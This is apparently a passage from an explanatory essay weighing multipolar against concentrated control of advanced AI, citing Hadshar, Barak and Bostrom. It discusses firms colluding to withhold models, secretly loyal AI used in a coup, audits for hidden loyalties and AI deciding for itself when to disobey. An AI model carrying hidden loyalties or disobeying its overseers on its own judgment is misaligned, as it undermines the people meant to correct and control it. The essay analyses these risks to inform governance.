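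δ ≥ 1 − 1/n,

where δ is how much a company values a dollar of next period's profit compared with a dollar now. Two companies can collude if δ is at least 0.5, while ten need at least 0.9. The small oligopoly that many optimists expect is therefore the kind of market where collusion is easiest. Collusion over power might consist of nothing more than an agreement that nobody sells their best models to the public. Customers could still switch between companies, but none of them would offer what the companies keep for themselves.

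Rival rulers could also divide the world between them. Suppose two equally strong rulers both want something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. Each can expect 40 from fighting and 50 from an equal split, so both prefer the split. Such deals tend to break down when one side grows stronger and wants more. Hadshar suggests AI might one day enforce them permanently, though she is unsure whether this will be technically possible. Each ruler could then keep a share of the world's resources, or even of space, for good. Neither could dictate to the other, so the world would still count as multipolar, but each ruler's subjects would have a single controller and no prospect of a rival replacing him.

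### What rivals are still good for

Rival powers have ended or outlasted some of the worst regimes. Hadshar notes that other countries conquered Nazi Germany and that the Soviet Union lost a long competition with states that were run differently. Bostrom warned that a global dictatorship would have no such rivals. This is a strong argument for having more than one controller, even if all of them are unpleasant at first, because some may improve.

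Rivals also give people somewhere to go. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 largely because so many of its workers were leaving, and the threat of losing workers can make a government treat them better. But this protection depends on governments needing their labour. A ruler with an AI workforce might not care who leaves, and other countries would have less reason to let migrants in if they no longer added much to the economy. The option to leave would then mainly protect people who had money or whom another country accepted out of kindness.

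Inside a country, independent companies and the government can check each other, but measures that restrain one can strengthen the other. Hadshar gives the example of audits for secret loyalties, which make it harder for a company to stage a coup. These audits would also stop a well-meaning company from secretly building in a way to switch its AI off if a president misused it. Government oversight of AI companies raises the same problem, since officials could abuse it.

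Barak puts more weight on the people who oversee those in power. He notes that legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive, and he wants oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI too. An AI auditor could read far more documents than a person, and it could be shown more secrets because its operators can erase its memory afterwards. He would rather rely on such oversight than on AI that decides for itself when to disobey, partly because an AI system in a classified setting may have too little information to recognise a power grab.

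Open-weight models let citizens and journalists have their own AI. A newspaper could use one to check every published government contract, and it wouldn't need to match the government's computing power. But it can't check contracts the government keeps secret, and even a very capable model wouldn't give it the right to see them. Open-weight models are also much less useful against an automated army, because the side with more machines has a large advantage.

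### The case for fewer controllers

Some people who worry about concentrated power still think the world needs some of it. Their main reason is that advanced AI might help people make weapons that are cheap to build and very hard to defend against, such as engineered viruses. Suppose each controller has a 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe this way. If the chances are independent, the total risk is

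1 − 0.99^n,

which is about 5 per cent with five controllers and 87 per cent with 200. Nuclear deterrence has had to restrain only a few governments. It would be less reliable against hundreds of groups, some of which might not care about retaliation. Developers also can't recall a dangerous model after publishing its weights.

The usual alternatives to having fewer controllers are to defend against the weapons or to control the materials. Barak thinks defenders will probably have the advantage in computer security but is less sure about biology. He supports having models refuse dangerous biological requests, mainly to give people time to develop better outbreak detection, faster vaccines and screening of DNA orders. People who want fewer controllers reply that defences would have to work against every such weapon, including ones nobody has invented yet. Controlling the materials could require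 so much surveillance that it would concentrate power anyway.

Hadshar accepts that a monopoly could reduce misuse, great-power war and the pressure to skimp on safety. But the struggle to become the monopolist could make all of these worse first, since losing would be so damaging. She also thinks that regulation, international agreements and better defences could manage the risks without a monopoly.

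A small number of AI projects could also have many decision-makers. A legislature could vote on what a national AI system may do. Hadshar and her colleague Will MacAskill favour an international body modelled on Intelsat, which managed a global satellite network. The new body would govern AI development but contract the work out to several companies. But Hadshar doubts that people could design such a body well enough from scratch, and the plan would fail if one company's AI suddenly left the others far behind.

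A bolder argument is that one secure ruler might be better than several competing ones. Dictators often repress people because they fear losing power, and many of their worst disasters came from ignorance. A ruler with no rivals would have less to fear, and one with an honest, superhuman adviser would have less excuse for ignorance. If AI made it almost free to keep everyone comfortable, even a mostly selfish ruler might do so.

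Hadshar considers similar arguments for a secure ruler in *Extreme power concentration* and doesn't find them very compelling. Spite and fanaticism would remain, and the people most willing to seize power may be unusually cruel. Even a kind ruler could impose moral mistakes that nobody else could correct. This is the weakest part of the case for a secure ruler, because everyone would have to accept an irreversible gamble on one person's character, and good advice doesn't help much if that person can silence the adviser.

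### Which worries a multipolar world answers

| Worry | Do several controllers help? |
|---|---|
| One ruler controls the whole world forever | Yes, unless the controllers agree to divide it permanently |
| A company uses secretly loyal AI to take over a state | Somewhat, if rivals can inspect its systems and a small part of the army isn't enough |
| A head of state uses obedient AI to end democracy | Very little, unless suppliers can refuse or other countries intervene |
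| Most people lose their economic leverage | No, and competition may speed it up |
| Someone uses AI to build a catastrophic weapon | No, the risk may rise with the number of controllers |

A multipolar outcome helps most with the first worry, which is also the hardest to recover from. The middle three depend more on who can give orders to the AI inside each country, and on whether anyone else can refuse those orders or find out about them.
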